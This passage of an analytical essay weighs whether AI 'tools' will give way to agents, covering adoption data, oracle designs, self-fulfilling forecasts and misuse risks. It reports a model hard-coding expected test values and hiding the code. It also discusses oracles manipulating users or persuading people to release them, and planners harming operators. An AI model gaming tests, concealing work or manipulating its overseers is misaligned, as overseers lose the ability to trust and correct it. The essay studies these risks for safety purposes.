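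This is close to what Gwern predicted, although people still reviewed two-thirds of the changes. It is harder to tell what the company lost. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that this measure misses many defects and code that will be difficult to maintain. A manager who sees only the number of merged pull requests has the same reason to cut review whether doing so is harmless or only appears to be.

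The company was unusually keen on AI, so its gains are probably near the top of the range. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves.

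Demirer and colleagues explain the falling numbers with a model of production in six stages, from lines of code to releases. If output at one stage grows by a factor $G_{s-1}$ and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, output there grows by

$$G_s = \left[\theta\, G_{s-1}^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how much a stage depends on what it receives from the one before, and $\rho$ measures how easily more of that input makes up for a lack of human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are about $\theta = 0.75$ and $\rho = -3$, so more input makes up for very little of the missing effort.

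Now suppose that AI could write unlimited code. Then $G_{s-1}^{\rho}$ becomes zero, so the second stage grows by a factor of $0.25^{-1/3}$, or about 1.59. Repeating the calculation for the remaining four stages gives a factor of about 1.09 for releases, so software releases would increase by only about 9% if people worked on the later stages just as they had before. In practice they would presumably move some of their time to those stages, and Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised.

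Agents that work alongside developers increased files, commits and pull requests by much more than this model predicts from their effect on code-writing alone. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with those later stages. This supports Gwern's argument because it suggests that the next large gain will go to whoever automates the next human step. But that step may involve more than giving approval. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* quotes Demirer as saying that people do some of the remaining work because AI isn't good at it.

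Faster production may also be worth less than it seems. Monthly releases of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise, either on iPhones or in the Android and Chrome stores. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have had no more attention to give. In either case, removing the reviewers would have produced more apps without attracting more users.

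### Choosing what to compute and what to observe

Gwern considers the argument about intelligence the more important of the two. It starts from the statistical fact that someone who chooses each observation based on earlier ones can often learn more from fewer observations.

Suppose a chemist wants to find, to the nearest degree, the lowest temperature at which a reaction starts, and she knows it is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If she has to choose all her experiments in advance, she needs about 1,000, one for each degree. If she can choose each experiment after seeing the previous result, she can try 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten experiments are then enough, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. In general, the number of observations needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ with a fixed list and to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$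 with an adaptive one.

The gain is usually smaller than this. For example, a trial might estimate the average effects of two treatments using 100 patients, where individual results have a standard deviation of 1 for the first treatment and 9 for the second. If 50 patients get each treatment, the variances of the two estimates add up to $1/50 + 81/50 = 1.64$. If the researchers notice the difference in variability early and end up with 10 patients on the first treatment and 90 on the second, the total is $1/10 + 81/90 = 1.00$. If results had varied equally under both treatments, an even split would have been best and adapting would have gained nothing.

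Gwern finds similar choices throughout machine learning. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on (called attention) and how long to keep computing. Training can choose which examples to learn from, and an automatic search can choose the network's design. A system can also query a search engine, run an experiment or play a game. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and so reaching positions that weren't in the records.

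However, these are very different kinds of action. AlphaFold relies heavily on attention but is clearly still a tool. Nothing outside the computer changes when it gives more weight to one part of a protein sequence, or when a network spends longer on a hard question. Much of Gwern's evidence therefore shows the value of flexible computation and is compatible with Karnofsky's proposal. AlphaGo also learned from the results of its own moves, but only within a game that its programmers could simulate perfectly and with little compute.

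The argument applies to tools mainly when the useful choices involve acting outside the computer. A system that designs chemistry experiments will learn faster if it can also run them. A person could approve each one, but that would bring back the bottleneck, and the ten experiments in the example have to happen one after another. The two arguments are therefore harder to separate than Gwern suggests, because the benefit to inference depends on acting often, which is also when human approval causes the most delay.

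### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, and then it behaves as a tool. If $\Pi_{\text{tool}}$ is the set of policies open to tools and $\Pi_{\text{agent}}$ the set open to agents, the second contains the first, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi)$$

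where $V(\pi)$ is how well a policy $\pi$ performs. The best member of a larger set can't be worse than the best member of a smaller set inside it.

This is correct but shows little, because it allows agents and tools to be equal. Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still think tools are just as intelligent. It also compares the best possible policies, whereas developers must use whatever policy their training finds, and a larger set of policies is harder to search. Gwern therefore adds two assumptions. The agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help. Where acting does help, it must operate long enough for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. A system that learns from a few thousand medical cases might not satisfy either assumption. Gwern grants that agents are harder to build, can need much more computation and sometimes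 need more data, but expects them to outperform tools eventually, especially on difficult and valuable problems.

The proof also doesn't account for the possibility that a hospital may choose a tool because it wants assurance that the program *cannot* change a prescription. An agent that has learned not to change prescriptions performs identically, but the hospital has to trust what it learned.

A direct test of the argument would give one model the same questions twice, first asking for an immediate answer and then letting it search, run code and revise. Both attempts would need equal computation, since otherwise the loop might do better only because it used more. Demirer and colleagues' GitHub figures provide a looser comparison. Autocomplete, which only suggests code for the developer to accept or reject, raised commits by 36%. Agents working alongside the developer, which can run the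 code, see that a test fails and try again, raised them by 109%. But the agents also used newer models, so the figures can't separate the benefit of the loop from that of a better predictor.

### Barak's reply

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents and that agents will be useful, but he doubts that their intelligence comes from acting. In his view, intelligence grows with the computation that developers put into a model, and the most efficient way to use a lot of computation is to train the model to predict a fixed body of data. A system that had to act and wait for a result before each of several trillion training steps would never finish. Barak compares the predictor to a forklift, with a light adapter on top that makes it a chatbot or an agent. For GPT-3.5, he put the predictor's share of the computation at 99.9%. He therefore expects tools and agents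 to specialise, with large static models supplying most of the intelligence and agents using it.

This is a good reply to the argument about intelligence. The language models inside today's agents acquired most of their knowledge of chemistry, law and programming by predicting text. Demirer and colleagues' data on developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release provide some further support. Their gain in commits stabilized while the agent used the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. The improvement seems to have come more from the model than from practice with the agent.

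He and colleagues give a reason to be careful with this kind of evidence. When they tried to measure the effects of model releases at their company, they found an equally large effect for an invented release in a month with no real one, because use of the tools was rising so steeply that any date would have looked important. Reinforcement learning also accounts for more of newer models' ability than it did for GPT-3.5's, so Barak's 99.9% is probably too high for them.

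Even if the figure were still accurate, it would barely weaken the economic argument. If one part in a thousand of the computation is enough to turn a predictor into an agent, then the conversion adds little to the cost, and anyone who sells a good predictor is also selling most of an agent. Barak's argument shows that a company could stop at the predictor without losing much intelligence, but it doesn't give the company a reason to do so.

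### Whether training for hard tasks produces drive

Gwern expects people to choose agents. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that developers may get agents even if they want tools. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book, holds that AI systems "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. The argument seems to go like this:

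1. Developers train models on increasingly hard problems and reward success.
2. Long, hard problems contain obstacles that nobody foresaw, so a model has to find ways around them to succeed.
3. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the model keeps it working towards a result when something gets in the way.
4. Developers can't choose to keep the effectiveness and leave out the persistence, because they reward results and don't write the mechanism that produces them.

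Their evidence includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Anthropic reported that the model occasionally passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Some users found that it then hid this code in other files. Nobody had asked for this, but training had presumably rewarded passing the tests.

The first premise is plainly true of current practice, and the second is plausible for long tasks. But hard tasks don't always require persistence. AlphaFold solved a very hard problem without pursuing a goal. The claim would be more accurate if it covered only tasks that need many steps with feedback between them. Tools could still do many of the others.

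The third premise could also be true in a weaker sense than Yudkowsky and Soares need. A search-based chess engine works around the obstacles its opponent creates, but it does nothing to arrange another game when this one ends. Training on finite tasks might likewise produce a model that persists only until the task is done. Returning the expected test values suggests this kind of persistence, because it is a shortcut to finishing the current job and has no obvious use beyond it. Hiding the code is more worrying, because it takes into account what the user would object to. Still, neither behavior shows that the model wanted anything after the session ended.

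Developers can also give a high score for stopping to ask permission and a low one for a forbidden workaround, so that persisting through every obstacle no longer scores best. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that training also rewards forbidden workarounds that go undetected, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a fair example. How much drive a system acquires would then depend partly on how well its developers can check its work, which gets harder as tasks get longer.

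### What developers are building

The large developers have been trying to build agents on purpose, whether or not training also produces drive by accident. If Anyone Builds It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft and Google made agents a theme of their developer conferences a few months later. By April 2026, about 90% of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied were labeled as written by AI.

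METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task such agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time the tasks take people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

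The latest figures are less certain than the trend. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are long enough. The horizon is also based on how long a task takes a person, and does not directly measure how long a model can run without supervision.

When an agent succeeds only half the time, Gwern's economic argument favors using it but also favors keeping a person to check its work. Suppose an agent completes an eight-hour task half the time, and an engineer needs an hour to tell whether it has. On average she spends two hours checking for every success, compared with eight hours doing the task herself. The agent saves her time, but without her checks half of the finished work would be wrong. The pressure to remove her depends on the length of task at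 which agents almost never fail, which is necessarily shorter than the 50% horizon. Long horizons are therefore good evidence that agents are displacing tools that suggest the next line of code, but weaker evidence that they will displace the people who approve the results.

### Bounded agents and rules

Much useful action is narrow. A program that trades one kind of bond has to act faster than anyone could approve its trades, but it doesn't need to understand politics or write its own software. A person can set limits on what it may buy and how much it may lose, then let it trade within them. If setting those limits takes ten hours and the program then makes a million trades, human approval takes an average of 0.036 seconds per trade, without delaying any of them. Gwern's argument about speed is a good reason for a firm to automate this program's decisions, but not to give it broader goals.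 Drexler's services rely on the same distinction between automating decisions and broadening goals.

Gwern quotes Bostrom's reply that a modern economy has far too many different tasks for anyone to write special-purpose software for each, and that some tasks would change before the software was ready. Language models strengthen this reply, since one general model can now do work that once needed many programs. A coding agent is also hard to limit tightly, because its usefulness comes from being able to run almost any code. Bounded agents look most promising for tasks like trading or controlling a power station, where engineers can list the permitted actions in advance.

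In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, substantially revised in March 2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes using law to keep AI within limits of this kind. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he wants governments to prevent anyone from building it until it can be guaranteed safe. He would allow systems with one of these properties, and systems with two under more precautions. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI", a broader category than Karnofsky's, since it includes a program that bids in auctions without asking anyone. Some of the apparent disagreement between Aguirre and Gwern is therefore about what "Tool AI" means.

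Under the demanding standard in Keep The Future Human's chapter *Engineering the future*, developers of autonomous systems would have to guarantee limits on what those systems can do. A guarantee here means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs about software will eventually provide that reason. For now, he says, such proofs work only for quite short programs and simple properties, which excludes anything like a language model.

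Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little by giving up general, autonomous AI. For example, scientists with powerful tools could still make rapid progress in medicine. He accepts that some cures would come later and calls this a real cost. But he argues that people can still have any real benefits of general AI later, whereas they might not be able to undo a disaster. This is persuasive if the delay is short or the risk is large. But people who die before a delayed cure arrives never benefit from it, so weighing the delay against the risk depends on probabilities that Aguirre and his critics estimate very differently.

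Keep The Future Human recommends that governments track the computing power used for AI, cap it by law and through hardware, and make developers strictly liable for highly autonomous, general and capable systems. Strict liability means that a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer wasn't careless. This affects a company's decision about whether to drop human review. Suppose dropping it saves a company $10 million a year and creates a 1% annual chance of an accident that costs other people $2 billion. The expected harm is $20 million a year. The company will keep the reviewers if it has to pay for all of that harm, but will drop them if it expects to avoid paying for most of it. Strict liability works less well on a company that would go bankrupt long before paying $2 billion, unless the company also has to carry insurance.

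Gwern allows that regulation and fear of disaster could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Liability reduces that pressure on companies that answer to the same courts, but not on two armed forces that each expect the other to let its drones fire without permission. Keep The Future Human notes that national bans are limited too, because developers can generally avoid them by moving abroad. Aguirre therefore wants countries to agree on what nobody may build, and focuses especially on computing hardware because, unlike software, it is expensive to make and difficult to copy.

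## How a system that only gives answers can still cause harm

Rules like Aguirre's would still allow a system that only answers questions, which AI researchers call an oracle. People act on an oracle's answers, so the answers affect the world even if nothing in the system aims at any effect. Harm can come from several sources, each of which needs a different precaution: plans that nobody can check, forecasts that change what they forecast, many people following the same advice, and users who want to hurt or manipulate someone.

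### Plans that people cannot check

Karnofsky relied on people to review a tool's plan before carrying it out. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) argues that such review won't work for many of the most valuable plans. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by reading it whether the protein will fold into the right shape.

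In the protein example, biologists can now check the shape against AlphaFold's prediction, and they could always make the protein and measure it. They still can't follow the oracle's reasoning, but they don't need to if they can test the result safely. Yudkowsky's point is stronger for plans that people can test only by carrying them out, such as a reform of the banking system, and for flaws that take years to appear.

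A planner also has to choose among far more plans than it can examine. Yudkowsky notes that even for the Rubik's cube, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20. A planner working on a harder problem will return some good-looking plan that its search happened to reach. Suppose it finds 1,000 plans that seem to work, ten of which seem to work only because of a mistake in its model of the world. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 1% chance of getting a bad one. But the mistake may make those ten look better than the sound plans, in which case the planner will put them at the top of the list, even if nothing in the system intends it.

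An obvious remedy is to require plans that the user can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is where the trouble starts, because the system then has to choose its explanations by their effect on the reader. In symbols, it looks for

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m} \; \text{match}\big(B(m),\, W(m)\big)$$

where $B(m)$ is what the user believes after reading message $m$, and $W(m)$ is what then happens. The message appears in both terms, so the system can improve the match by informing the user or by changing what happens. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing, and the prediction was accurate.

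Karnofsky replied in the comments that a fixed procedure could print the plan and answer questions about its effects, without scoring anything by how the user reacts. Developers would read the output, adjust the program if a plan looked dangerous, and carry out a plan only when they were satisfied with it. Yudkowsky objected that every plan has a vast number of effects, so the procedure must select which to mention. For example, a plan to free up storage space might work by deleting everyone's music, and a system that had no information that people value music might not mention the deletion.

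This objection was stronger in 2012 than it is now. A language model asked about that plan would very probably mention the music, because it has learned from human writing what people care about. But this knowledge helps only with effects that the system has foreseen, so it doesn't help with the ten plans that look good because of a mistake in its model.

### A planner for hypothetical problems

In 2021 Yudkowsky discussed a more careful version of the proposal with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Ngo imagined a system that takes a goal and a description of a situation, and outputs a plan for getting from the situation to the goal. The system would treat every situation as an exercise, whether real or invented, and wouldn't be trying to achieve anything in the real world.

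Yudkowsky accepted that the idea is coherent and that such a planner might be somewhat safer than an agent. But if someone gives it a description of the real world, its answer is a plan for the real world, and a line of code is enough to start carrying that plan out. His claim is that the danger lies in the structure of planning itself. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People want AI to solve problems that they can't solve themselves.
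2. To do this, a planner has to search through many courses of action and select one for where it leads.
3. Some courses of action that lead to the goal also harm people, for example by disabling anyone who might interfere.
4. The search excludes these only if the planner's scoring takes the harm into account.
5. So the selected plan may be dangerous whether the planner carries it out, prints it for people to follow, or treats the whole problem as fiction.

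To separate this from any idea of malice, Yudkowsky suggests imagining a faulty time machine that has no mind and outputs whatever will lead to the most paperclips. If killing the people who run the machine would lead to more paperclips, its output will reflect that. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly locates the problem in the "actual raw difficulty of the search" rather than in an AI that makes decisions.

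This version of the argument avoids part of Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence. Thorstad objected that power may be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. But a planner that selects plans *only* for their usefulness would include whatever is useful, including power. It is unclear how closely a real planner would resemble this one. A system that learned to plan from human examples, for example, has also learned that people reject most plans that involve killing someone, and this affects which plans it produces.

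Ngo replied that part of a plan works with the people who will carry it out, and part may work against them. He suggested that training might make the cooperative part far larger, though he didn't claim that the two could be cleanly separated. Developers could, for example, train the system to output short, high-level descriptions, which leave little room for hidden details. The system might then spend 99% of its effort on the problem itself and 1% on influencing its users.

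Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs microscopic machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators. He also doubted that a short description could be both safe and valuable. For example, a program that prints "go save the world" is safe but not valuable, because people could have thought of that themselves.

The percentages probably matter less than how much the planner gains from modelling people. Ngo later asked how much extra reward a system would get from modelling humans compared with becoming better at engineering. A protein designer would gain almost nothing, because no fact about its users changes how a molecule folds, but a system that plans a company's negotiations would gain a great deal. Yudkowsky responded that abilities can arise without direct reward, just as humans evolved to make hand axes and outwit one another and ended up able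 to build nuclear power stations. This is a fair warning about very general systems, but AlphaFold and GraphCast show no sign of developing abilities this way.

Yudkowsky accepted one kind of oracle. He said that if a machine-checkable mathematical proof were enough to save the world, he would switch to working on that. A proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones no matter how the prover found them, so the prover's reliability hardly matters. But he didn't think any such proof would be enough, because he wanted AI to do something that would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. An oracle could fall far short of that standard and still do a lot of good in mathematics, chemistry and software.

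The most promising protection against harmful plans is a test that doesn't depend on the planner, such as a proof checker, a laboratory experiment or a critic that other people developed. Developers can also restrict the planner to steps that people understand, or have it stop at a plan that is good enough rather than search for the highest score. All of these methods have drawbacks. For example, a planner limited to familiar steps won't find the unfamiliar ones that people wanted its help to find.

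### Plans that turn the tool into an agent

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested one way a good plan might be dangerous. If a tool must find the best plan for achieving some goal with its controller's resources, one of those resources is the tool itself, which is clever and fast. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

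This wouldn't have to be explicit in the plan. The plan might be a complicated scheme that has this result as a side effect, or it might lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends. In the second case, the tool would act through people without anyone changing the software.

A commenter objected that one can ask for a limited result. An agent told to make a million paperclips and stop would be disobeying if it kept making them forever. The reply was that telling a tool to *suggest* a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Both points are right, but they concern different instructions. Limiting the final result rules out an agent with an endless goal, but it still allows one that makes a million paperclips by dangerous means.

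The argument also assumes that the tool's model of the world includes the tool. A route planner doesn't represent itself as something that could drive, so it will never recommend that it drive. A language model does represent what language models can do. If a company asks one how to process 10,000 invoices a day, running a language model in a loop is a sensible answer, and many companies would act on it without being deceived. Armstrong's conclusion is therefore plausible, but often for the same ordinary reasons that Gwern gives for expecting agents to replace tools. The recommendation is sinister only when the tool's new role is hidden in a plan that people can't check.

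Developers could forbid plans that use the planner itself. This would stop the simplest cases, but a plan could still recommend buying somebody else's agent or training a new one.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can cause harm by changing how people act, although forecasting seems safer than planning because it doesn't tell anyone what to do. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability of a bank run, in which so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them. If the forecast is below 50%, customers stay calm and the probability of a run is 5%. If it is 50% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the probability is 95%.

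If the system forecasts 5%, the forecast is correct. If it forecasts 95%, that is correct too. A common way to score forecasts is by squared error. When the forecast is $p$ and the true probability is $q$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

For $p = q = 0.05$ this is $0.05 \times 0.9025 + 0.95 \times 0.0025 = 0.0475$, and for $p = q = 0.95$ it is also 0.0475. One forecast makes a run 19 times as likely as the other does, but accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

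A predictor could settle on the harmful forecast without any preference for bank runs. Suppose its developers keep retraining it on what happened after its earlier forecasts. If it starts by forecasting a 60% chance of a run, and runs follow in 95% of cases, retraining moves its forecast towards 95%, where it is very accurate. If it starts at 40% instead, the same process takes it to 5%.

Things are worse if the system takes its own influence into account. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which customers react more gradually. If the newspaper publishes a forecast of $p$, the probability of a run is

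$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Here 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming, since $f(p) = p$ for each. The expected squared error is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%. If the system instead forecasts a run with certainty, the probability of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected squared error falls to 0.054, the lowest available in the example. The system therefore gets its best score by overstating the danger of a run and helping to cause one.

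Squared error is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only self-confirming forecast doesn't get the best score. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs rules for yes-or-no questions that avoid this in a model that includes audits of the forecaster. For questions with more than two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues show that no scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to self-confirming ones.

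They suggest changing the training instead. Developers can hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast, so that training never rewards a forecast for what it causes. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a self-confirming forecast, and which one depends on the starting forecast. In their bank example, repeated retraining from 70% leads to 90%, while retraining from 50% leads to 10%. This method removes the incentive to manipulate customers, but the bank's survival then depends partly on luck.

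### An oracle that earns its score only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the influence from the score altogether. Each time someone asks their "counterfactual oracle" a question, a random device decides whether to hide the answer. It usually doesn't. In that case the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally the device hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer for accuracy. The oracle's reward is

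$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 otherwise, $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity in question, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. The oracle earns its reward only where nobody has read the answer, so the best it can do is predict what will happen if nobody reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke intended this design for a deliberately bad case, in which the oracle is an extremely intelligent agent, escaping would earn it the maximum reward, and some message would persuade people to release it. Sending that message would be an ordinary oracle's best strategy, but their oracle gains nothing from it, because by the time anyone reads the message the oracle has shut down with a score of zero. This works only if the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion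 from a diagram of causes and effects. The actual state of the world no longer influences the reward, so the oracle no longer has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

One drawback is that the oracle learns only from the answers nobody sees. If the device hides 1% of answers, a system that needs 10,000 scored examples must answer a million questions. Someone also has to create the situation the question asks about. For example, the oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment will work only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is hidden. Nobody may ask a second oracle the same question in the meantime, because the first might then predict a world that the second has influenced.

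Another cost is that the forecast may be wrong about the world in which people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When it published a forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast therefore made $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$ after a forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. (The self-confirming forecast for this company would have been 10.5.)

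The design also removes the oracle's reason to cause harm, but its answers can still cause harm. Suppose rumours are already spreading, and the probability of a run is 60% if the newspaper publishes nothing. The counterfactual oracle will forecast 60%. In the first bank example, publishing that forecast raises the probability to 95%, and someone still has to decide whether to publish it.

For warnings, however, it is useful to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. If an oracle says that a dam will burst unless somebody acts, its users hope to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that a forecast of risk should be self-negating in this way. It also describes an oracle whose answers are hidden only within its model of the world, so its users can read every real answer. The oracle's accuracy then depends on how well the model represents a world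 without those answers, and developers can't check this as directly as they could by actually hiding some.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe another design, an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers its users consider safe, or in the extreme case only yes or no. This makes it hard to hide a dangerous plan in an answer, as long as the oracle is rewarded for one answer at a time. Otherwise, two oracles that each supply half of a longer message might together produce something harmful. Short answers offer little protection from self-fulfilling forecasts, though, because a single "yes" can start a bank run. They therefore recommend asking it only questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

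### Many people following the same advice

A forecast can also fail because too many people act on it. In the earlier airport example, the motorway took 32 minutes, the ring road 35, and the road through town 44. Suppose 1,000 drivers ask for a route at about the same time, and each extra 100 cars adds 2 minutes to the motorway or the ring road. If the tool recommends the motorway to everyone, the journey takes $32 + 20 = 52$ minutes, which is 8 minutes longer than going through town, even though the motorway was the fastest route when each driver asked.

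If 575 drivers took the motorway and 425 the ring road, both journeys would take 43.5 minutes. To achieve this split, the tool has to predict how drivers will respond to its recommendations and show different routes to different people. This solves the traffic problem, but the tool now chooses its recommendations for their effect on drivers, and it would need to change them if half the drivers began to ignore it. That makes it more like an agent by Kenton and colleagues' criterion. Its goal is narrow and probably harmless, but a tool that managed the demand for medicines or shares in this way would have considerable influence over people's lives.

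Shared advice can also turn scattered mistakes into simultaneous ones. Suppose each of ten electricity companies has a 10% chance of failing to foresee a surge in demand. If they use separate forecasting systems whose errors are independent, the chance that five or more fail at once is about 1 in 600, and companies that fail can usually borrow power from the others. If all ten use the same system, the average number of failures is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten fail together, leaving none able to help the others.

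Using several independently developed systems reduces this risk, although an individual company may not gain much from choosing the second-best forecaster. Products with different names may still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same underlying language model. Shared mistakes are a weakness in Drexler's plan to have AI critics check AI proposals, which is probably why it matters that people develop the critics separately.

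### Help with dangerous work

A system with no goals of its own can still cause harm by helping a user who has harmful ones. Someone who wants to make a weapon will get more help from a system that gives better answers. How much more is an empirical question, and governments and AI companies have worried about it most in biology.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble a procedure with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers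 switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did. Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

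Other measures favoured the models somewhat. On one of the easier tasks, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

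Models of this kind had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but they helped the participants very little. The participants' records suggest this was because the models, though good at explaining routine procedures, often gave wrong details on a task that required precise ones, and beginners couldn't spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, apparently because watching someone do the work by hand taught them something that text did not.

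The trial is reassuring about inexperienced people using the models of mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who could spot a wrong detail and correct it, or about people using the considerably stronger models that companies have released since. Even a small benefit could matter if enough people try. If 1,000 people attempt something that 6.6% of them could do unaided, a 1.3-fold increase in the success rate would add about 20 successes.

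Removing a system's goals does not stop people from using its answers to cause harm. Developers can train the system to refuse, put a filter between it and the user, or give the full version only to people they have vetted. Bengio and colleagues propose using a predictor without goals as a filter. Governments and suppliers can also control the materials needed to act on the advice, which works even when the advice comes from a textbook. Filters can also block honest users, because a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may ask the same question.

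### Persuasion

A beginner in a laboratory has to turn text into skilled work, but a manipulator only needs people to read or hear it. One would therefore expect language models to help a manipulator more than they helped the beginners.

Suppose that canvassers persuade 1% of the people they meet to give money to a cause, and that a program persuades 3%. The program is three times as effective, but it still fails to persuade 97%, and giving a little money is easier than abandoning a political party or a religion. The program's low cost may matter more than its skill, because a campaign can afford only so many canvassers, whereas a program can hold a million conversations at once. Even if it persuaded only 1% of those people, it would bring in 10,000 donations.

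In a case like this, the system writes the text to serve an aim that somebody else has chosen. But a system can also produce persuasive text when nobody asks for it, as when developers reward an adviser for getting its advice accepted. Drexler's alternative objective would remove that reward, but it wouldn't stop a fundraiser or a fraudster from asking for the most persuasive letter the system can write. Developers have much the same options against such requests as with dangerous biology, except that a persuasive letter is far harder to recognise as harmful, because a charity and a swindler may want nearly the same one.

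## Scientist AI: an attempt to build a predictor with no goals

Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed that their oracle might already be a dangerous agent, and tried to remove its reasons for manipulating people. Bengio hopes to train a predictor that never acquires a goal. He calls it Scientist AI and has founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. If it works, people could ask it about drugs, policies or the plans of other AI systems, and it would not choose its answers for their effect on the reader.

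### The 2025 proposal

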